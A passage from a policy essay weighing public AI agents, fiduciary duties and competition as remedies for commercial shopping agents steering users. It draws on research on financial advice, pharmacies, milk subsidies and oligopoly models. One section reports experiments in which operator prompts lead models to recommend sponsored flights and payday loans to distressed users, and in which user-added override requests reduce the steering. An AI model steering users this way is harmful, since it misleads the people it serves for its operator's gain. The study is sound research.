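*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the duty. Courts in only some American states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, so the paper compares sales of deferred annuities in places near state borders. In these contracts, a saver pays an insurer now for income later. The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the products sold by a quarter of a percentage point a year, or about $250 on savings of $100,000. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16 percent.

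Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate two effects of the duty. It raises fixed costs, which drives out good and bad firms alike, and it raises the cost of giving bad advice in particular. They found that both effects mattered, whereas opponents had argued that the duty would add fixed costs without changing the advice. In their simulations, the advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. The results for rules stricter than any state has tried depend heavily on the model, and annuities are only one product, but this is the strongest evidence that a legal duty changes what advisers recommend.

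Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value moves with investments the saver chooses. Sales were about five times as sensitive to what the broker earned as to what the investor gained. After the US Labor Department moved to impose a fiduciary standard on retirement advice, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent. Sales also became more responsive to expenses, and insurers made relatively more low-expense products available. The insurers' response is relevant to shopping agents because if the agents stopped rewarding sellers for generous commissions, sellers would have less reason to pay them and more reason to cut prices.

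*Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) tested its title question using the retirement plan of Oregon's public universities, where new members could use a broker only in some years. Members who chose brokers tended to have less financial experience. When brokers were no longer available, the kind of member who would have used one turned more often to target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds that becomes less risky as retirement approaches. The broker clients' portfolios were about as risky as portfolios based on those funds but earned significantly less after adjusting for risk, partly because brokers' fees averaged 0.9 percent a year.

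So the brokers did worse than a good default, but someone who would otherwise have left the money in cash might still have gained from using one. Similarly, someone who would otherwise have taken the first offer they saw could be better off with a commercial agent that steers them than with no agent. A law that eliminated such agents would help only if something better replaced them.

### Advisers who believe their own bad advice

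The argument so far assumes that advisers know better and that money corrupts their advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) gives strong reasons to doubt this. The study uses Canadian financial firms' records on thousands of advisers and hundreds of thousands of clients, including the advisers' own investments. If commissions were the whole problem, advisers would sell expensive funds to clients and buy cheap ones for themselves.

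When investing their own money, the advisers traded too often, chased past returns, diversified too little and bought expensive actively managed funds. After fees, they trailed the market benchmarks by about 3 percent a year, much as their clients did. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, which suggests they weren't holding bad portfolios just so they could truthfully tell clients they owned the same funds.

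Banning commissions would not correct these advisers' mistaken beliefs. They were loyal in that they recommended what they bought themselves, but their clients still lost money. This is consistent with the finding that brokers respond to commissions, since the studies cover different countries and products, and advisers can be both mistaken and swayed by money. Firms that depend on commissions may also prefer to hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. If so, the conflict of interest harms clients through hiring, and a ban would help only slowly, as firms hired and trained different people.

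The same problem could easily affect AI agents. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of marketing, sponsored reviews and bad financial advice, so an agent that earns nothing from a sale may still recommend the product with the biggest advertising budget. Honest mistakes like this fall outside a duty of loyalty but can breach a duty of care, which requires competence and an effort to check whether the advice is good. Lange argues that a company breaches this duty if it could detect a pattern of harm and does not look. The Canadian result counts equally against public agents, whose main selling point is also the absence of a conflict of interest. A public agent built on the same models would make the same mistakes.

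### Britain's ban on commission

Britain went further than imposing a general duty. The Retail Distribution Review, a set of reforms that took effect at the end of 2012, banned advisers from accepting commission from the companies whose investment products they recommended to ordinary savers. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead, and to hold higher qualifications. The ban did not cover mortgages or life insurance.

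The ban changed what advisers sold. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the regulator found that sales of high-commission products had fallen and that product charges had dropped by at least the amount of the old commissions. The ban's effect on access to advice is disputed. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, and several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers. Critics say this opened an "advice gap", because people with modest savings will not or cannot pay hundreds of pounds for advice that used to look free.

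Defenders of the reform answer that advice was never free, that the banks were also pulling back after earlier mis-selling scandals, and that much of what disappeared was selling rather than advice. Europe Economics found little evidence that advice had become significantly less available, and most advisers said they could take on more clients. In the regulator's surveys, the share of adults who had taken regulated advice in the past year rose from 6 percent in 2017 to 8 percent in 2020, a modest recovery that still left more than nine in ten without it. The government and the regulator accept that there is a gap, whatever its cause, and have since designed a lighter service called "targeted support", in which firms make suggestions to groups of similar customers.

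Schoar worried that the ban on commissions would favour advisers who belonged to a fund company over independent ones, or lead to other kinds of side payment. An adviser employed by a fund company has a reason to prefer its funds even without a commission. Amazon's shopping assistant is in the same position, so a ban on commissions from outside sellers would not remove its conflict of interest and might even strengthen Amazon against independent agents. Schoar preferred a fiduciary standard because it lets firms decide how to organise their business. She was less hopeful about disclosure because Germany had made advisers explain at the start of a session how they earned their money, and this had no noticeable effect.

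The advice gap should be smaller for AI agents. A human adviser spends as many hours on a small account as on a large one, while software can serve another customer fairly cheaply. But serving each customer still costs something, and people who now use a commission-funded agent might have to choose between a subscription and a worse agent. A public agent could most obviously serve these people, so a strict duty on companies could strengthen the case for providing one.

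### The American rules that courts struck down

Imposing the duty at all can be hard, as the United States shows. The Labor Department oversees retirement plans under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. Its 1975 regulation treats someone as a fiduciary adviser only if they meet five conditions, including advising the client regularly. A broker who persuades a retiring worker to move a lifetime's savings into an annuity may advise that worker only once, and so escape the duty when the worker most needs its protection.

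The Labor Department proposed a broader definition of a fiduciary in 2010 and withdrew it the next year. It issued a new rule in 2016, parts of which applied from June 2017. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in March 2018 by two votes to one. The majority held that fiduciary status under the law depends on a relationship of trust and confidence, and that people who earn money only from completed sales are ordinarily selling, not advising. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to apply a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation but still allows them to earn commissions. The Labor Department issued another fiduciary rule in April 2024. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeal in November 2025, leaving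 the 1975 test in force.

A company whose agent is free to consumers and earns commissions from shops could use the appeals court's reasoning to argue that its agent is a salesperson. Genasci Smith and colleagues would avoid this by having Congress write the duty into law. They take ERISA as their model because it makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A statute would be safer than a regulator's reinterpretation of an old one. The closest proposal so far is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026, which would register agent providers with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents to benefit their providers to the user's detriment. The bill was still a discussion draft when the Stanford brief came out in August.

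Even so, the 2016 rule had a large effect on annuity sales for a rule that courts never allowed to apply in full. Firms had begun to change their products because they expected it to take full effect. The threat of a duty can change how companies behave for a while, though the effect probably wouldn't last if courts struck down several such rules.

### Did fiduciary advisers discipline the brokers?

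The studies suggest that competition from fiduciary-only advisers wasn't enough to make brokers give decent advice, though advocates of a public agent sometimes cite those advisers as proof that a loyal competitor improves a market. Fiduciary advisers were available in Boston when brokers there were talking the actors out of index funds. They were also available in the states where brokers owed no fiduciary duty, yet binding the brokers in other states still raised returns by a quarter of a percentage point, a gain that competition alone had not produced.

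Brokers and fiduciary advisers seem to have divided the market. In Oregon, the savers who chose brokers were less experienced. Advisers who charge openly for advice attract people who know what advice costs, and many of these advisers turn away small accounts. In a German trial of free, unbiased advice, the investors who most needed it were the least likely to take it up. None of these studies directly measured how brokers respond when a fiduciary adviser opens nearby, so competition may still improve brokers' conduct somewhat. Over several decades, many American brokers have moved from commissions to fees, and competition from fiduciary advisers may be one reason, along with cheap index funds and the threat of regulation. But the direct evidence is for the effect of the duty itself, and a public agent that relied on setting a good example would probably attract careful customers first.

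### Enforcement and the need for a comparison

Supporters of public advisors reply that a duty protects users only to the extent that it is enforced, and that a court cannot tell whether an agent was disloyal without knowing what a loyal one would have recommended. Ordinary lawsuits are a weak threat because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues concede, users usually cannot see a breach and each one loses little. If a company gains s from steering a purchase and has a probability p of being penalized for it, steering is profitable unless the penalty exceeds s / p. With a gain of $10 and a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $10,000 per purchase. Making the company give up its $10 gain, a standard remedy in fiduciary law, would hardly deter it.

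Public enforcement can change that calculation, because a regulator that finds steering in a sample of purchases can fine the company for all of them. But enforcement needs staff and money. In 2012 the United States moved supervision of mid-sized investment advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission to the states, without changing the advisers' fiduciary duty to their clients. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) found that client complaints against these advisers rose by 30 to 40 percent relative to those against advisers who stayed under the federal regulator. The rise was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and the advisers who responded most to the weaker oversight mainly served less sophisticated clients.

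The lack of a public agent for comparison is less of an obstacle to enforcing these duties than it may seem. Some breaches can be proved without any comparison. If the law forbids an agent's operator to take money from sellers, the company's accounts will show whether it did. If the law allows payments and forbids only steering, a court can use a log of the options the agent found to compare the one it recommended with the others. The most informative comparison is with the same agent after the payment or the sponsor's instruction has been removed. A regulator could run that test without a public agent, and would not need to check whether two different agents had seen the same offers.

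These answers all depend on legal access to a company's accounts, logs and systems. A public agent would let outsiders make at least a rough comparison without asking the company for anything. This would matter most where the legislature has not imposed a fiduciary duty or the regulator cannot afford to enforce one.

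## The case for leaving it to competing private agents

A public agent or a fiduciary duty may be unnecessary if companies can earn more from honest advice than from steering. That is possible because steering often costs the user more than it earns the company. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the sponsored flight cost about $750 more than the other one, using the midpoint of each price range. At the highest commission they tried, 20 percent, the booking site would earn about $270 on the sale. A customer who understood this would be better off paying $300 for an agent that picked the cheaper flight, and the company selling that agent would earn more than one that steered. Defenders of competition expect some company to make that offer.

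### Selling the absence of a conflict

The clearest offer so far comes from Anthropic, whose February 2026 statement *Claude is a space to think* promises that its chatbot "will remain ad-free". That rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertisers' influence on the answers, and unrequested product placements. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with advertising would have a reason to look for something to sell, not only for the cause. Anthropic objects even to ads that stay separate from the answer, because they would reward it for prolonging conversations. It also expects advertising to spread once revenue targets depend on it.

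Anthropic has so far kept its promise not to run ads. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the filing. The revenue, for the first half of the year, came from subscriptions and usage fees for its models. In late November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out ads, though its listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position. Other companies have promised less. OpenAI keeps ads out of its more expensive plans, and Meta says Muse has no ads but intends to charge sellers commission.

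Anthropic's promise also has gaps, since it covers advertising but does not mention commission. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish and says the user, not an advertiser, should initiate them, but a company could follow that principle and still collect a fee from the seller. Anthropic says that Claude's only incentive today is to be helpful and that it would "like to preserve that", which is a hope more than a commitment. If it changes its mind about advertising, it promises only to be open about its reasons. Keeping ads out of Claude also does not stop a travel site that rents the model from writing its own instructions. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight in 28 percent of the trials by Wu and colleagues. Amazon and Google, which both sell a great deal of advertising, own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power.

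Even so, a specific public promise is useful. A company that secretly broke one would risk prosecution under existing laws against deceiving consumers, and a court could more easily decide whether it had broken a promise of "no advertising" than one of "loyalty". But these laws do little about a company that promises nothing.

It's less clear that consumers will pay to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, so its growth is weak evidence of what households want. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, who in June called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

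### Asking for a table

Users may be able to undo steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments by Wu and colleagues on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the flight test, it kept the operator's instruction to favour the sponsoring airlines and added a short request to the customer's message. It tested four requests, each at most thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and ran each one 100 times on every model.

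| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
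| List every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table brought the rate down to 1 percent or less on eleven of the twelve models; the exception, a small IBM model, was at 8 percent. On GPT-4o, the customer's request for a table lowered the rate from 45 percent to zero, while an operator's system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer lowered it to 26 percent. Asking for an independent adviser was the least effective request, perhaps because some models treated it as role-play and kept following the operator.

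GPT-4o judged which flight each answer recommended. With another judge, the open-weight models' starting rate was 71 percent instead of 47, but the table request brought it below 2 percent under all three judges. The main result therefore looks solid for these models, though they don't include Gemini, Grok, Claude or any recent OpenAI model used in ChatGPT.

However, the winning request asks for a table and also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, that rule worked nearly as well without the table. The rule suits two flights with similar schedules, but it would be a poor way to choose health insurance. The customer's message also listed both flights, so the model could not hide the cheaper one. An agent that does its own searching could produce a neutral-looking table of only the options its operator prefers.

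Maier and colleagues stress that the request works "only if the user knows to write it". They want schools to teach it, and they expect more price-comparison services to appear, as Skyscanner and Kayak did for flights. A sponsor could then overcharge by little more than the time and effort of checking is worth to the customer. But people who don't notice steering have no reason to check. A browser maker or consumer group could automatically add the request to every message. Operators might respond with stronger instructions, and developers train many models to obey the operator over the user when the two conflict. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which follows instructions closely, still chose the sponsor 13 percent of the time when the customer told it to disregard the operator.

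Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest, and a user described being in financial distress, the OpenAI models brought up such loans in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a keyword search that also counts replies warning against the loans. The researchers estimated that error at below 2 percent after reading 30 replies, a small sample for so precise an estimate. They argue that someone who needs money today cannot shop around, so neither better prompting nor comparison sites would help. They did not test this, since they tried the four requests only on flights, but even a neutral table of payday lenders would list only bad loans. Maier and colleagues conclude that only safety training can protect these users.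 Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders in the original experiments, so such training is possible, but competition may not encourage it much when the people harmed are unlikely to switch.

### Running a model at home, or asking a second one

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need an operator, so nobody else writes the system prompt or collects a commission. Some of the models that Maier and colleagues tested are small enough for a good laptop, but the most capable open models need far more computing power, and Tan and colleagues argue that only a few organisations can currently afford to adapt and run them. Most people would have to rent one from a hosting company. If the host charges by usage, it earns the same whichever flight the model picks. A dissatisfied customer can also switch to another host and keep using the same model.

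Independent agents also need access to online shops. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that a federal appeals court had lifted an injunction Amazon had won against a shopping agent from the start-up Perplexity. The court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses the site. The ruling matters for competition because a shop that can shut out other agents can leave its customers with only its own. Amazon may still try to block agents by technical means.

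Asking a second agent is easier. If Muse suggests $300 headphones, the buyer can ask another company's chatbot whether a cheaper pair would do. Agents that earn money from different sellers will often disagree, which gives the buyer a reason to look further. But they may recommend the same bad choice if both take commission from the same large shop, so the best second opinion comes from a company that earns nothing from the sale. People use agents to save effort, though, and someone who checks every purchase loses much of that benefit.

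### Objections to a state-run agent

Opponents of public AI think the state would do worse than these imperfect private remedies. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued in a reply to Klein in the Washington Examiner that government is fairly good at routine work with clear rules, such as sending out Social Security checks, but can't produce commercial services quickly or efficiently. He points to Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website, which failed at launch despite years of preparation, and to the tax authority, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems. He expects politicians to fight over where to put public data centres and to demand union labour or American equipment. He thinks the government should use AI tools but shouldn't develop its own, just as it shouldn't build its own phones.

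A public agent that rented its model would avoid most of these problems, but not slow procurement. OpenAI's agents now run on the GPT-6 series, about a year after GPT-5.1 appeared. A ministry that named a model in its contract and took eighteen months to sign would therefore launch with an outdated one. It could instead buy a service and let the supplier update the model, but then it would have to check each new model for bias.

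In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, attacks Sitaraman and Pascal's paper line by line. He thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such staff exist in AI. Unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, he expects them to keep leaving for companies. He also criticizes Sitaraman and Pascal for ignoring partnerships that already work. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, for example, rely on contractors for the closest thing the country has to national AI infrastructure. Lockwood writes that it "just makes no sense" for the government to develop its own capacity to train leading models.

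Lockwood's argument about cost partly supports a public agent, since he says that most of the money goes into infrastructure and models, not into applications such as a tool for veterans' benefits. He also dismissed fears of monopoly on the grounds that the industry had no clear path to profit. That claim is weaker now that Anthropic has made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. His claim that the industry is fiercely competitive is stronger, though competition alone would not stop steering.

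A public agent might also crowd out the private ones that behave best. People who worry about conflicts of interest are the most likely to choose it, and they are also the most likely to pay for an ad-free agent or donate to a nonprofit such as Consumer Reports. Suppose an ad-free company has fixed costs of $500 million a year, charges each subscriber $240 a year and spends $140 of that on serving them. It breaks even at five million subscribers. If a free public agent attracted one million of those, the company would lose $100 million a year, while a rival funded by commissions might lose few users. The government could reduce the damage by charging for its agent, though that might exclude people with little money. It could also subsidise any agent that takes no payments from sellers, whoever runs it.

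Taxpayers would also fund something that many people already get free. At a hypothetical $50 per user, a public agent with 20 million users would cost $1 billion a year, some of it paid by people who never used the agent. Supporters can reply that free commercial agents have a cost too, because sellers may raise prices to recover the commissions. This is a good answer for Muse but a weaker one for the free version of Claude, which takes no money from advertisers.

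### Why companies may not expose each other's steering

The case for competition assumes that an honest company gains customers by telling people how its rivals steer them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why an honest company may not gain customers this way. The paper examines why companies hide prices that they could reveal at almost no cost. Printer makers, for instance, advertised cheap printers but not the cost of ink, which over a printer's life came to ten times the printer's price. Only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Hiding a price is profitable when enough customers never think about the extra cost. If all customers were suspicious, they would assume a hidden price was high, and hiding it would backfire.

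Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests ignore extras such as parking and room service when they book, then spend $20 on them during the stay. The example assumes that the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, because the extras bring in the other $20. A rival, Transparent, then offers a $100 room with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. But a guest who hears the warning can still book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, perhaps by taking a taxi so that she needs no parking, at an inconvenience worth $10. Her stay then costs her $90, including the inconvenience, instead of $100 at Transparent. Hilton loses money on her and Transparent gains nothing, so neither hotel has a reason to inform guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

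The same numbers show who pays when only some guests are unaware. If a share α of guests buy the extras, competition sets the room price p where revenue covers the cost:

p + 20α = 100

Counting the inconvenience, an informed guest pays p + 10, which is less than Transparent's $100 whenever more than half of guests are unaware. If three-quarters are unaware, the room costs $85, so unaware guests pay $105 in total and informed ones pay $95. Competition returns the profit from hidden charges to customers, but unaware guests subsidise informed ones.

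A free agent is like the underpriced room, and the purchases it steers users toward are like the extras. Suppose an honest agent has to charge $100 a year, while an informed user can avoid a free agent's steering with $30 worth of effort. She will choose the free agent, so an honest company that publicized steering would mostly teach people to use its rival's product more carefully. Asking for a comparison table reduces the effort, which makes the honest agent even harder to sell. Two remedies that defenders of competition rely on, better prompting and honest rivals, therefore conflict. The better prompting works, the less reason informed people have to pay for an honest agent, while people who don't know how to prompt this way keep the free one profitable.

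This argument is weaker when even informed users can't avoid the steering, for example because the agent never shows them the better offers. Those users would then have good reason to pay for honest advice, and an honest company would gain by exposing its rivals. The argument also matters less if the honest company can support itself by selling to businesses, as Anthropic largely does.

A good enough free public agent would attract the informed users whom a paid one cannot. But these are the users from whom a commercial agent earns the least. Hilton would likewise prefer to be rid of its informed guests, but it can't turn them away without losing the others too. If a public agent took the informed users, the commercial company would save the cost of serving them and keep the users it steers.

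## Do private firms behave better when a public rival enters?

Whether a commercial company would be glad to lose its informed users depends on how many captive users it has, how far it can steer them, and how good the public agent is. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice.

### A steering model

Suppose a company earns money only by steering its users, and gains whatever they lose. It must steer them all equally, and can take up to £40 a year from each. Attentive users can leave for a public agent that doesn't steer, while captive users never leave. Steering aside, the public agent is worth £10 less to an attentive user than the company's, and switching takes effort she values at £5, so she leaves if steering costs her more than £15.

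The company can limit steering to £15 and keep everyone, or steer by £40 and keep only the captive users. If a share m of its users is captive, exploiting them pays when

40m > 15, or m > 37.5%

Below that share, the public agent protects even people who have never heard of it, but above it, only those who leave the private firm are protected. Both the £15 limit and the 37.5 percent threshold change with the quality gap.

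| Public agent's quality disadvantage | Most the company can steer without losing attentive users | Captive share above which it gives them up |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £5 | 12.5% |
| £10 | £15 | 37.5% |
| £20 | £25 | 62.5% |
| £35 or more | £40 | None, since nobody leaves |

A much worse public agent has no effect. A better one limits steering more tightly, but it also makes attentive users less profitable to keep. Suppose half the users are captive and the public agent is worth £20 less to each user than the company's. The company keeps everyone and steers by £25. If the government then improves its agent and halves the gap, the company can earn £15 per user by keeping everyone, or an average of £20 across all users by taking £40 from each captive user and letting the rest leave. It chooses the second option, so captive users' losses rise from £25 to £40. The attentive users leave and bear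 £15 in effort and lower quality, so they are £10 better off. On average, users are £2.50 worse off. A public agent's arrival could do the same harm if the risk of attentive users leaving for a private rival had previously held steering to £25.

Other income from users makes the company more reluctant to lose them. If it also earned £20 a year in subscription profit from each user, it would compare earning £35 from every user with earning £60 from each captive user, and the threshold would rise from 37.5 to about 58 percent.

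### Public pharmacies in Chile

Chile's drug market split in a similar way. Three chains held about 80 percent of it, faced no price controls and had been caught colluding in 2008. In October 2015, a left-wing mayor responded to public anger by opening a public pharmacy. His popularity rose sharply, and mayors from every party copied him. By the end of 2018, 146 of 344 counties had a public pharmacy.

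*The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) measured how private pharmacies responded to public ones. Public pharmacies charged on average 34 percent of the private price for the same drug. The law requires them to operate as nonprofits, and about two-thirds bought most of their drugs through a state intermediary that pools their orders with those of public hospitals. But they were inconvenient. Each county had only one public pharmacy, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. The public pharmacies also had shorter opening hours and longer waits, and they stocked an average of 2.2 products per active ingredient, compared with 15.2 at private ones.

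Atal and colleagues estimated the effect of public pharmacies from differences in when counties opened them. Simply comparing counties with and without one would be misleading, because those that opened one were richer and already had higher drug prices. Bigger counties and those with left-wing mayors tended to open theirs earlier, but the order otherwise had little to do with local incomes or drug prices, and delays in sanitary permits held some openings back. They followed monthly drug prices and sales in 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018, and compared the changes after each opening with changes elsewhere. Before the openings, prices and sales had been moving much as they did elsewhere, so mayors probably weren't just reacting to a trend.

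Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the same market were selling about 4 percent less, and their prices had risen by 1 percent. Both effects were still growing.

Atal and colleagues attribute the price rise to private pharmacies losing their most price-sensitive customers. Losing customers gives a firm a reason to cut prices, but if the remaining customers care less about price, the firm can charge them more. In Chile the second effect was stronger. Prices rose by 0.7 percent in markets where private pharmacies were close to a public one, compared with 1.3 percent where they were farther away, perhaps because the nearby ones had more customers to lose.

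The evidence on how the public rival's quality affects private firms is inconsistent. Atal and colleagues write that private prices rose more where the public pharmacy offered less variety, but their table of results shows a larger rise where its range was relatively wide (1.3 percent) than where it was narrow (0.7 percent). If the table is right, a better public rival left customers who stayed with private pharmacies worse off, as can happen in the steering model.

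People who switched to a public pharmacy saved about $144 a year, while those who stayed with private ones paid $2.20 more. Among people with chronic illnesses, those who switched saved $551 and those who stayed paid $8.40 more. Since few people switched, the average saving was only $3.40, or 1.6 percent of drug spending. With a public pharmacy in every county, the total saving would be $61.5 million a year, 8.6 percent more than the pharmacies would cost. Ignoring the rise in private prices would overstate the saving by more than 60 percent.

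These sums are based on the assumption that people bought as much medicine as before, and they leave out most of the inconvenience. Atal and colleagues estimated that the extra travel costs someone on an average wage about $14 a year. They found no effect on avoidable hospital admissions but could not rule out a modest one.

Opening public pharmacies saved money overall, even though it left most customers slightly worse off. It may also have won votes. In a trial during the 2016 local elections, Atal and colleagues gave some customers of private pharmacies a leaflet about their county's public pharmacy. Reported support for the mayor was about 6 percentage points higher among those who got the leaflet, though the result was only marginally significant. A government might likewise gain votes from a public agent even if commercial agents steered most of their remaining users a little more.

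### Government milk in Mexico

Most earlier studies of public competition found that private prices fell, as Atal and colleagues acknowledge. In Mexico, the state company Liconsa sells milk at about a third of the private price, and taxpayers cover 40 to 50 percent of the cost. More than 90 percent of households include someone eligible, such as a child or an elderly person. But buyers have to go to a particular store at a set time, sometimes as early as 6:30 a.m., and the milk tastes worse than private brands.

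Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022), in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, studied what happened when the government opened more than 1,500 milk stores, mostly using a panel of households that recorded everything they bought. After a store opened nearby, private milk prices fell by about 2.3 percent. Prices of soft drinks, yogurt and cereal did not fall in this way, so a general drop in local demand is an unlikely explanation. Households 5.8 kilometres closer to a government store paid about 5 percent less for private milk that resembled the government's. They paid only about 1 percent less for other private milk, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

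Private sellers also seem to have watched the government's price. In August 2013 Liconsa raised it by 33 centavos a litre after inflation, and the price of private brands rose by 34 centavos within about a week. The government had begun paying farmers more for raw milk in June, but private prices did not move until Liconsa's did. This is only one episode, but it suggests that a public price can hold down private ones.

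Jiménez-Hernández and Seira then built a model of households' choices to find out where the benefit came from. About three-quarters came from access to the cheap milk and the rest from lower private prices. Overall, the milk was slightly better for households on average than receiving the programme's budget in cash, though richer households would still have preferred the cash. Cash would have been better on average if private prices had not fallen, or if the programme had hidden costs of more than about 8 percent.

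The researchers also simulated vouchers for private milk, which did worse than cash because sellers raised prices by 26 centavos for every peso of subsidy. Subsidising any agent that takes no payments from sellers carries a similar risk, because some of the subsidy could end up as higher subscription prices.

### Why prices rose in one country and fell in the other

Both public rivals charged about a third of the private price, were less convenient, and competed with a few powerful private firms. But government milk reached more of its market than public pharmacies did. It made up 13 percent of the urban market by value, and even among richer households about 15 percent bought some in a given month. Public pharmacies had about 4 percent of their market. A private firm has more reason to cut prices when it could lose more customers.

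Another difference may be that milk buyers did not have to choose one seller. About half of the households that bought government milk in a given month also bought a private brand, so private sellers could still win some of their business by cutting prices. Someone who enrolled at a public pharmacy for a monthly prescription probably moved most of their regular spending there, which left private pharmacies with less reason to compete for it. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, a company would still have a reason to treat people well if they kept its agent and used a public one for a second opinion, but not if they left altogether.

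Public competition had little effect on private prices in either country. Even a public rival that charged a third as much changed them by only 1 or 2 percent, and most of the benefit went to people who used the public service.

### The theory of mixed markets

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, at least one of which, usually a public firm, has a different goal from the rest. The standard model comes from *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989). In it, one public firm and n private firms sell the same product and decide at the same time how much to make. The private firms maximise profit, while the public firm maximises welfare, defined as consumers' gains plus the profits of all firms, including its own.

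Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, sets out the mathematics. The price is a − Q, where a is the size of the market and Q is total output. A firm that makes q units has costs of f + kq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The public firm makes

q₀ = a(1 + k) / [(1 + k)² + nk]

and each private firm makes

q = ak / [(1 + k)² + nk]

The public firm expands output until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. Private firms stop earlier to keep the price up. If the public firm is privatised and also maximises profit, each of the n + 1 firms produces a / (2 + k + n) units. The following example uses a = 42, k = 1 and three private rivals, and leaves out fixed costs.

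| | One public firm and three private ones | Four private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the public or privatised firm | 12 | 7 |
| Output of each other firm | 6 | 7 |
| Price | 12 | 14 |
| Consumers' gains | 450 | 392 |
| Firms' profits | 234 | 294 |
| Welfare | 684 | 686 |

The public firm lowers the price but also lowers total welfare, because it produces too much of the output itself. Its last unit costs 12 to make, while a private firm could make one more for about 6. The benefit of extra output outweighs this waste when there are one or two private rivals, but not when there are three or more, because the private firms then already compete fairly hard. In that case, a public firm that cares about welfare should act as if it wanted only profit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1986) calls this result "rather paradoxical".

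This result is weaker evidence against a public agent than it may appear. With these costs, the welfare loss never exceeds about half a percent. In the example, consumers gain 58 while firms lose 60, so anyone who cares more about users than about company profits would keep the public firm. If the public firm can commit to its output before the others choose theirs, public ownership is always better. The result also compares public and private ownership of a firm that exists either way. With only the three private firms, the price would be 16.8 and welfare would be 635, so adding the public firm raises welfare by 49, minus its fixed costs. Those fixed costs may be the more serious problem for an agent.

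The waste also depends on each extra unit costing more to make than the last. If every firm could make any number of units at the same cost per unit, the public firm would sell at cost and private firms would produce nothing. Software is closer to constant cost, since the thousandth request costs about as much to answer as the first. But the public agent would take the whole market only if people thought it was as good as the private ones.

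Poyago-Theotoky also reviews models in which firms compete on quality. Typically, a consumer's net benefit from a product of quality s and price p is θs − p, where θ is how much that consumer cares about quality. Depending on the assumptions, a public firm may bring about the best possible outcome, or it may offer too little quality while its private rival offers too much. The basic version assumes that consumers can see the quality of what they choose. In one model of competing hospitals, patients are unsure of quality, and the public hospital may offer better care than its rival if patients value quality highly.

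A public service can also get worse as more people use it. *Luck Out or Outpay?* (2025) models a market in which the people who value a service most buy it privately and the rest rely on a free public option with limited capacity. A private firm can gain by supplying fewer people, because those it turns away crowd the public option and make paying more attractive. With several private firms, each gets only a share of that gain, so together they supply more than a single firm would. If a public agent has a fixed computing budget, slow replies at busy times could similarly drive people back to commercial agents.

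### What carries over to AI agents

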